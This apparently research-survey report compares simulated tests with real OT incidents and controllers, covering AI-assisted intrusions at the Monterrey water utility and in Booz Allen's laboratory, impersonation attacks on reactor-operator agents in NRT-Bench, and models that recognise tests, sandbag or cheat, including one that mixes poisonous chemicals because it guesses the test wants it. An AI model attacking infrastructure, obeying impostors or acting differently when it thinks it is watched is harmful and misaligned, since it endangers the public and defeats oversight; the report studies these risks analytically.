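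The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In the last test, they found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the same tests as eight scenarios in which the models met every objective.

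The score of eight out of eight counts objectives met, not attempts, so it isn't a success rate. A model that failed four times and succeeded on the fifth would still have met its objective. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder the factory would have had to be before the models failed. *PLCBench* is more informative on this point because its agents failed often enough to show where the difficulties were.

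Pogorelec reports that the laboratory's firewalls, separation between parts of the network and security software on individual computers slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way. An alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and 16 minutes is very little time for that. Organisations often take more than a day to detect an incident, so even a model that took ten times as long would often have had enough time.

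The models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and default passwords, much as a skilled engineer might. Whether the laboratory was easier to attack than a given factory therefore depends partly on whether the factory has changed its passwords. Booz Allen's testers were impressed by how quickly a single run combined work that had previously taken several specialists days. That speed should carry over to real facilities better than the perfect score does, since identifying unfamiliar equipment from its responses depends little on how one laboratory was set up.

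Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* page advertises both the Chantilly laboratory and the company's security services for industrial systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a separate test of 18 models, in which the company also reported that its countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95%. At about the same time, the company added a product to its AI security tools. An independent test would be very useful because Booz Allen built the target, chose the objectives and sells defenses against such attacks, though this doesn't make the factory results false.

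The robot arm is real equipment, so its movement is a more direct physical result than anything in *PLCBench*. A person had to approve the movement, because the rules required the models to stop for permission before any physical action. Moving an arm is also not a very demanding test of control, since a network scan was enough to swing the one in Duggan's 2005 report. Agents in *PLCBench* often failed at a harder task, keeping a process in a harmful state while the PLC's program acted to restore normal operation.

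## What intrusions at real facilities show

In January 2026, an intruder using commercial AI models broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried to reach its industrial systems from there. Although the attempt failed, it is still the most detailed public case of someone using AI against the operational technology (OT) of a working facility, so it is a natural case for checking predictions from simulated tests.

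### The Monterrey water utility

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts. The intruder used Claude to plan the attack and to write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write it up in Spanish.

Once inside the office network, the intruder used Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's equipment and its office computers and has a web page for monitoring and control. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude identified the gateway and classed it as an important target. It then read manufacturers' documentation and tried many likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had entered the OT.

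Accounts differ on how much of this was Claude's initiative. Dragos says Claude identified and investigated the gateway independently. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the intruder was looking for data to steal until learning of the gateway, and then instructed the model to attack it. Both accounts can be true if Claude found the gateway and the intruder then decided to attack it. In that case, the Monterrey intrusion is evidence that a model can recognise an industrial target unprompted, but not that it would attack one unprompted.

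A person was certainly involved throughout. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands carried out by AI across the wider campaign, which also hit Mexican government agencies. That is about one prompt for every five commands. The number of people involved is uncertain. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

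### Would the tests have predicted this?

An agent that recognises a gateway but can't get into it roughly fits the results of *CritBench*, which used models of about the same age. In those tests, agents with a basic scaffold did well at interpreting substation files and much worse at changing a live server.

But a success would have been just as easy to explain from the same tests. If the utility had left a default password on the gateway, Claude might well have got in, and we could have attributed that to the skill with ordinary IT systems it showed in the tests. The result depended heavily on one password, and a test can't measure how good the passwords are in Monterrey.

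A single failure is also weak statistical evidence. Suppose one simulation implies that an intruder like this gets into the OT 30% of the time, and another implies 60%. A failure has a probability of 70% under the first and 40% under the second, so it favours the first by less than two to one. Someone with good reasons to trust the second should hardly change their mind.

*PLCBench* and the live *CritBench* tasks also begin beyond the point where the intruder stopped, so we can't use the Monterrey intrusion to confirm or refute their results. Booz Allen's laboratory tests did include the boundary between office and control systems, and the models met every objective in those tests, as Townsend reported. Those models were newer, and they often relied on default passwords. We can't tell from the two cases whether better models or weaker passwords explain the different outcomes.

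### Human attackers had trouble with transfer too

Two earlier attacks, neither known to have involved AI, show how hard it is to turn access into the intended physical effect.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now called Triton, on its controllers. The safety system detected a fault and shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, concluded that the shutdown was an accident and that the intruders had probably wanted the ability to cause physical damage. The intruders spent almost a year in the target company's networks before they reached a computer used to program the safety system. They installed the malware soon after gaining that access, which suggested to FireEye that they had already built and tested it on equipment that is hard to obtain.

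If so, the attackers had their own testbed, and their result did not transfer to the plant. Either the plant differed in some way from the testbed, or they had not tested long enough to encounter the fault.

In December 2016, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut off roughly a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. In a 2019 reassessment, the security analyst Joe Slowik argued that the attackers had planned something more destructive than the blackout, which early accounts had treated as the goal. They also tried to disable devices that protect the grid's equipment, apparently so that the equipment would be at risk of damage when operators restored the power by hand. The attempt failed because of the attackers' mistakes. Slowik inferred the plan from the malware and the order of events, so it remains an interpretation, but it explains why the attackers targeted the protective devices.

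Both attacks would be awkward to score in a simulation. The Kyiv attackers would pass a test that counted opened circuit breakers, though they probably fell far short of what they wanted. If the test counted physical damage instead, the Triton attackers would fail, even though their botched attack on a safety system stopped a plant, which can be very expensive for the owner.

The two cases suggest that success on a copy of the equipment, even for skilled people with months to prepare, is a poor guarantee of success on site. AI agents may not fail in the same way, because they may make fewer coding mistakes than these teams did or correct them faster.

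### Knowing how to break the machinery

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, collected reports of about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, spying and ransomware. A few reached machinery or were meant to, and Help Net Security argues that what set these apart was whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it.

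At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed the settings of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Profero, the company that handled the response, attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. Malware called ZionSiphon, meant for Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of an error in its code. Its developers had made it spread by USB stick but had not written a working version of the part meant to interfere with the water. The oldest attack in the collection also required the most knowledge. It used fast16, a tool with parts dating from 2005 that secretly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, and writing it required an understanding of nuclear weapon design.

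ZionSiphon also contained an ordinary programming mistake, so a lack of engineering knowledge doesn't fully explain its failure. But the general pattern is plausible, which makes it important to ask what AI adds.

Dragos wrote in its account of Monterrey that current models sped up well-known techniques and made OT more visible to intruders already in the office network, but did not provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, but adds that AI increases the number of attackers who can target OT. Help Net Security goes further, arguing that such attacks have been rare because attackers lacked the knowledge that a model supplies when it recognises a gateway and explains its importance.

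These views conflict less than they seem to, because a technique the security industry has long known can still be completely new to the person using it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* itself states that the intruder had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT) and that the AI provided it. That matters because far more criminals know how to break into office networks than into control systems.

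Help Net Security's conclusion is too strong for the evidence from Monterrey. Claude showed that it could recognise a gateway, not that it knew how to destroy a compressor. Better evidence of that kind of knowledge comes from the laboratory, where agents in *PLCBench* worked out how to push simulated tanks and heaters into harmful states. Nobody has yet published a case in which an AI model supplied such knowledge to an attacker who then damaged a real plant.

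Dragos also concludes from the case that preventive measures are increasingly insufficient and that plants need to monitor their OT networks. But in Monterrey a preventive measure, the password, appears to have kept the intruder out.

### Later cases, up to December 2026

In August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States, reading and writing data on poorly protected controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory lists damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences.

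This is the field evidence closest to *PLCBench*. It suggests that AI-written tools can communicate with real PLCs outside a laboratory, though the advisory gives no success rate and doesn't describe how much the attackers contributed themselves. The agencies believe that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor as saying that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. Proctor runs Frenos, the company behind the attack-planning tests.

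This activity is separate from a campaign that US agencies attribute to Iran-affiliated hackers. Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together* explains the difference. The Iran-affiliated group interfered with safety functions and falsified operators' displays, whereas the warning about AI-generated scripts concerned reconnaissance by attackers whom nobody has named. Confusing the two would give the impression that AI-written scripts had already caused those effects.

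The Iran-linked campaign expanded from one manufacturer's equipment to several between February 2025 and August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). The group behind it has also been implicated in attacks on refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. Unfamiliar controllers evidently did not stop the group for long, although they stopped most of the models in *PLCBench*.

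In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, all reported within a few days. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure. Neither of those two caused a major disruption. The Swiss agency's advisory described breaches of IT systems, so these cases do not show that an agent reached a control system. Part of Dragos's assessment from the spring now looks out of date, because the company had not yet seen autonomous agents compromising infrastructure.

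So far, the cases with physical effects and the cases with a documented role for AI are different ones:

| Case in 2026 | Described role of AI | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Planned and carried out much of the intrusion | Failed to enter the gateway |
| Siemens PLCs in the US | Wrote the attackers' scripts | Read and wrote data on controllers |
| Swiss infrastructure operators | Agents carried out the attacks | Broke into IT systems |
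| Israeli food producer | None described | Destroyed compressors |
| French supermarkets | None described | Tampered with refrigeration |

The pattern may partly reflect what investigators can see. Someone repairing a compressor cannot easily find out whether the attacker had asked a chatbot about refrigeration beforehand.

### What incident records leave out

In the Swiss figures, 80% of reported attacks by AI agents succeeded, but that share depends on which attacks people report and may not be the agents' true success rate. Suppose agents attacked 100 organisations and got into 10. If four of those 10 reported it, and only one of the other 90 noticed and reported a failed attempt, four of the five reported attacks would be successes, even though the true success rate was 10%.

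The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a utility may be more willing to disclose an attack it stopped than one that succeeded. Some of the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily. The agency has not explained why its first notice described every known attack as successful while its later count included a failed one.

Failed attempts are especially hard to count. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses. Attempts to write data came from a single machine. In *PLCBench*, by contrast, nearly every agent that obtained a reading went on to change something. Many of the real requests may have come from people who were only mapping the internet, so this difference doesn't show that the benchmark is wrong. Anyone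 calculating a success rate for real attacks must first decide what counts as an attempt.

The known cases of AI use probably also overrepresent careless attackers and commercial models. Investigators know about Monterrey in such detail because researchers recovered material from servers that the attacker controlled. According to Check Point Research, an earlier spying campaign that used Claude was discovered only through Anthropic's monitoring of its own service. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private, properly secured machine would escape both kinds of discovery.

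Public databases inherit these gaps. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the Monterrey entry in an international incident monitor, bases its classification on a press article. Such a monitor could easily miss an attack that never reaches the press, and it may make a widely reported one look more important than it was.

Even a complete record would describe older models. The intruder in the Mexican campaign used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, among other models. Anthropic's newest model when the campaign became public in February 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, so the intruder can't have used a newer public Anthropic model. By the time Dragos published its analysis in May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was completing AISI's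 industrial range in some attempts. The failure in Monterrey therefore offers water companies little reassurance, because attackers have since been able to switch to newer models.

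## Agents that control or operate plants: from simulator to site

Agents that operate equipment are better documented publicly than attackers are, because companies announce these projects and research laboratories publish measurements. Most of the agents used on real equipment are learning controllers, which are much narrower than the language models in the attack tests. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The program makes many bad choices early on, so developers usually train it in a simulator.

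If a controller trained in a simulator works on site, the simulator must have been accurate enough to train it. Only some of the published cases, however, help to show whether the controller's score in the simulator predicted its performance on site.

### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running case is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Weather changes disturbed the process, and conventional automatic control had not coped. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

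Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, trained a controller to set those two valves. Yokogawa (2022) describes a simulator based on the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data, so the team may have used both. Engineers then ran the controller on past operating data to see how it would have responded to problems. They also ran it on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller set the valves directly only after those six months.

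From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could return to ordinary control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A simulator without operators could not have shown that staff might switch off a controller that was working well.

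Yokogawa (2023) reports that control remained stable for about a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that maintaining the column's level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The 40% is not a saving for the whole plant. In a 2026 talk, an ENEOS manager said the technology had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk, but a chemical company would be unlikely to keep using a controller for four years if it spoiled the product.

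Yokogawa's accounts are less consistent about whether the controller coped with changes to the plant. The company announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. In a later case study, it describes a new version, refined with data from the site, that started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, though this may have been a different shutdown. Either way, the model first trained in the simulator was not in use for all four years of operation.

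Yokogawa (2025) announced that the method was since in use at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with several such controllers running acid gas removal. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In initial results, use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, fell by 10% to 15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

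None of these announcements gives the savings that the simulators had predicted, so they show that the simulators were good enough for training but not how accurate they were.

### Fusion devices

Fusion researchers, unlike the chemical companies, have published a comparison of how their controllers performed in simulation and on a real machine. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken apart. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained controllers for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Each controller read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second.

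The researchers took several steps to stop the controllers from depending on details of the simulator:

- They changed the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution from one simulated run to the next, within ranges taken from real experiments. The controllers could not see these values and had to cope with any combination.
- They added the sensor noise, delays and power-supply errors that they had identified on the real device.
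- They ended a simulated run with a large penalty if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator represented badly, so the controllers learned to stay away from them.

The last step makes it possible to train a good controller in an imperfect simulator, but it wouldn't help if a fault or an attacker pushed the equipment into those conditions.

On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed over to the learned one, which the researchers did not retune. In the basic test, they wanted to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the chamber for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

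A year later, some of the same researchers tried to make the controllers more accurate. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, measured the boundary error of three controllers both in the simulator and on TCV:

| Controller | Error in simulator (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) | TCV ÷ simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 | 1.209 | 1.8 |
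| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 | 2.0 |
| Updated training, scored more strictly on shape | 0.178 | 0.863 | 4.8 |

Simulated error was lower than real error every time. The first controller did worst both in simulation and on the real device, TCV. The third had half the second's error in simulation but a larger error on TCV. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the third controller was less able to cope with this. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge (one run of the machine), so the order of the second and third controllers could also be due to chance. In a harder test with a more complicated plasma shape, the controller lost control after 0.58 seconds and the plasma collapsed (a disruption).

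Similar controllers have since run on other tokamaks. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested four controllers on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, and the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge. But each worked with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, which staff sometimes change between discharges. When the plasma received more heating than in the reference case for training, one controller kept the plasma's centre on target but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. Controllers from a second round, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target.

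A comparison of two controllers in simulation can also remain true on the real machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, found in simulation that a learned controller was about as accurate as the existing one and demanded less of the coils. Both findings held on the real device in China, in seven discharges the researchers chose as representative. The position error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The researchers had added a simple correction for errors that build up over time, to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine.

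In another DIII-D experiment, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a controller trained on recorded data adjusted the plasma's rotation when the target changed, but with a consistent offset. At one point, the rotation moved back towards its target without any contribution from the controller, so anyone who looked only at the final error would have wrongly credited the controller with good control.

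Research tokamaks can also tolerate a failure rate that a public utility, such as a waterworks, can't. In one series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 38% ended in a disruption. Researchers try to avoid disruptions, which can damage the machine, but they can start another discharge afterwards.

### Cooling systems that learned on the real plant

Google's data centre cooling projects often appear alongside these cases, but they provide little evidence about simulators. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so the developers let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the direct-control version and does not mention a simulator. Every five minutes, the system predicted how different settings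 would affect energy use and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety limits. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% as the system collected more data.

The later trials in commercial buildings are better documented. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained their controller on records from the real cooling plants and retrained it daily on the newest data. They cite as an advantage that this method needs no detailed physics model of each building. To measure the savings, they alternated days between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one, which evened out much of the weather's effect. The savings were 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

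*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as reinforcement learning but leaves out the data centres because no public primary source confirms which kind of controller Google used. Luo and colleagues, though, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether or not both projects count as reinforcement learning, their controllers learned from the plants they controlled, so neither project involved transfer from a simulator to a site.

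Learning this way is possible where mistakes are mild and reversible. Luo and colleagues could accept small breaches of some limits, and a shopping centre that is slightly too warm for an hour is only a nuisance. But as with digital twins, the plant's records contain few emergencies.

The three best-known cases relied on different safeguards:

| | Distillation column | TCV | Google data centres |
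|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Set two valves | Set 19 coil voltages | Choose cooling settings |
| Learned from | Simulator, later refined with site data | Simulator with varied conditions | Data from the real plant |
| Limits | Fixed rules and interlocks | Penalties in training for passing operating limits | Narrow operating range, checked twice |
| Trial before direct control | Six months of advice to operators | Simulation only | Advice to operators from 2016 |
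| Conventional control | Operators could return to it | Started each discharge | Operators could return to it |

The TCV team could skip the stage in which the controller only advises operators, because its experiments lasted a second or two and nobody depended on the output. Skipping that stage would have been riskier at the Yokkaichi plant, which was making a product for sale.

### Network defenders

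Reinforcement learning has also produced agents that defend computer networks. The usual step up from simulation is emulation, in which real operating systems and software run on virtual machines. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CybORG, which simulates a manufacturing plant's network of 12 machines. CybORG also has an emulator with the same actions, which the paper argues keeps the gap between simulation and reality small. Matching the actions makes transfer possible, but researchers would still have to run the same agents in the simulator and the emulator to find out whether their performance holds. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that CybORG lacks some of the actions available to human defenders.

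In *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) report a more direct result from CyGIL, a training environment from Canada's defence research agency. They found in preliminary experiments that agents trained in its simulator were fully proficient when moved to the emulated network. Training took minutes in the simulator and days in the emulator.

Conditions favoured transfer because, as *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) explains, software generates the CyGIL simulator automatically from data collected on the network it copies. The result suggests that the copy was good. An agent could still fail on a different network, or on the same one after staff had changed it. An emulated network also does not show what happens to a pump when a defender disconnects its controller.

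### Language models as reactor operators

All the controllers above receive a fixed set of measurements and choose from a fixed set of actions. A language model can also read a procedure, discuss a problem with colleagues and respond to something nobody listed in advance. But somebody can also try to deceive it through the messages it reads.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all using the same language model, acted as a senior reactor operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. The plant was a text simulation with 14 measurements, such as pressure and temperature, which changed according to fixed rules. An attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing as, for example, a regulator, a manager or a supplier. The attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical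 safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, so no AI judge had to decide whether a conversation was harmful.

Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In one, an attacking model wrote new messages in response to what each team did. In the other, they replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against every team.

| Model | Success of newly written attacks | Success of replayed attacks |
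|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks and better against replayed ones. The difference on new attacks, based on 574 runs per model, is too large to be luck, but the difference on replayed attacks is only four sessions out of 149 and could easily be luck. The new attacks are also more realistic, since a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies. However, the replayed attacks were a filtered selection, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap between results on new and replayed attacks.

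Of the replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the models therefore had almost entirely different weaknesses, but this pattern is close to chance. If each model had failed independently at its observed rate, we would expect about 55 attacks to defeat at least one model and almost certainly none to defeat all four. With only one replay of each attack per model, we also can't tell a lasting weakness from bad luck in that run.

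The more useful finding is that a safeguard that worked with one model failed to transfer to another within the same simulator. In one set of conditions, adding the safety adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. With 72 runs in each condition, that rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the same benefit. According to the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed. A plant owner who replaced the model would have to test the safeguards again.

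Lee and colleagues state that their simulator is too abstract for conclusions about reactor physics. They acknowledge that they created some of the recorded attacks against one model, which may have biased the set, and that the largest effects need repeated runs. Fixed rules, standing in for a human, decided whether to approve important actions. A human might have caught some of the attacks or been fooled by others. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the risk at a real reactor. But whether an agent obeys someone posing as a manager depends on how the model interprets messages and hardly at all on how the plant's water heats up, so this kind of failure could well appear at any site where an agent acts on messages.

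### What narrow controllers can tell us about general agents

The narrow controllers show that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful if engineers know roughly where it is wrong. Most of the precautions around them do not depend on how the controller works inside. An engineer could give a language model the same two valves, limits and off switch, and have it advise operators for the same six months. A model that needs several seconds to choose an action would be far too slow for TCV, but it would be fast enough for slower processes. Google's system acted every five minutes, and the Yokkaichi operators acted about every 15.

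The results carry over much less well. The TCV team could list the main uncertain properties of its plasma and vary each one within a measured range, but nobody can list everything a general agent might meet at a plant, from a mislabelled valve to a forged email. The finished TCV controller also gave the same output for the same readings, whereas a language model's answers can vary between runs and its supplier may replace it with a new version.

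Even for narrow controllers, the successful cases are a selective sample. ENEOS looked for a process with useful data and a clear benefit, and companies rarely announce trials that failed. We therefore don't know how often controllers trained in simulation work on site, let alone how often general agents would.

A general agent might have an important advantage in being able to notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. The TCV controller had no way to report that the plasma's resistance was unusual. But *NRT-Bench* tests whether agents resist manipulation, not whether they know when to hand over to a person. An agent that asked for help every few minutes would also save its operators little work.

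The evidence applies more directly if a language model builds a narrow controller instead of running the plant itself, along the lines *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* proposes. The program that has to transfer is then fixed, with known inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it much as Yokogawa tested its controller. If the agent later revises the program, those tests don't cover the new version.

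## Whether agents behave differently when they think the plant is simulated

Most attack tests measure a capability, or what an agent can do when it tries. Others measure a tendency, or what it does when it has a choice. In *NRT-Bench*, for example, agents could refuse an impostor's request but sometimes didn't. Findings about tendencies are harder to transfer from a simulation to a real plant, because an agent's choices may depend on whether it treats the plant as real.

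### Why realism matters more for tendencies

An agent that makes a simulated tank overflow has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the tank was real. A crude simulation can be enough to show this ability if it requires the same skill as the real task.

Suppose an agent running a simulated tank notices a water level reading that may be wrong. It can stop the pump and call someone, or carry on and meet its target. If it thinks the tank is simulated, it has no reason to expect damage from carrying on. If it thinks it is in a safety test, stopping is the obvious way to pass. Either way, the water company learns little about what the agent would do with a real tank.

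Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model that recognises a capability test may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. But evaluators can check a success for cheating, and a success achieved without cheating still shows that the model has the skill.

A test's instructions and rules can also affect an agent's choices. *PLCBench* told its agents that they were working on an authorised testbed, and AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms. Both conditions are reasonable for measuring capability, but an agent's willingness to attack under them is poor evidence of its willingness elsewhere.

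### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. Researchers detect it by asking the model directly, by checking its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by looking for patterns in its internal activity that differ between tests and real use.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked whether each one was a test or real use. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. The transcripts were mainly chats and coding sessions, which are very different from a stream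 of tank levels, so these scores may not apply to plants.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The rate at which models mention being tested without being asked varies widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

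A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts with the strongest internal signal mostly weren't the ones that produced remarks about being tested. The signal might partly reflect the different style of the two sets of prompts, so it doesn't prove that the models had recognised a test, but it does mean that a model not mentioning a test is only weak evidence that it hadn't recognised one.

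### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on laboratory and household tasks with a hidden hazard. In some settings the model gave a single answer about what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones.

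All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Alt warns that, if this holds more generally, simulations will underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use.

But part of the gap may come from differences between the settings. Suspicion was about three times as common in the single-answer settings, where models acted unsafely in 21% of episodes, compared with 43% in the step-by-step settings. A rough calculation from these averages gives a gap of about five percentage points even if suspicion had no effect. DeepSeek's behaviour varied far more between settings than the average, so the settings could account for more of its 15-point gap.

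Suspecting a simulation did not always make DeepSeek cautious. In one episode, it identified the situation as a simulated test and considered that refusing might be the correct response. It then guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas. An agent's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behaviour as much as whether it recognises the test.

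Researchers can also raise or lower a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. In one example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), raising this awareness made a model carry out a harmful request that it had refused. In another, lowering it had the same effect.

Such experiments are hard to interpret because altering the model may affect refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested for this effect in QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. They identified the 5,000 internal units whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level for other text. Remarks about tests almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10%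 of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the units' direct contribution to refusal. The rest could include the effect of awareness that the model didn't express.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

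Changing the environment instead of the model can have a large effect. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues on agents built on Google's Gemini models, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. The less realistic test made the agents look worse, the opposite of Alt's concern. Because both the realism and the nudges changed, the result doesn't show how much realism alone contributed.

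### A simulated life-support plant

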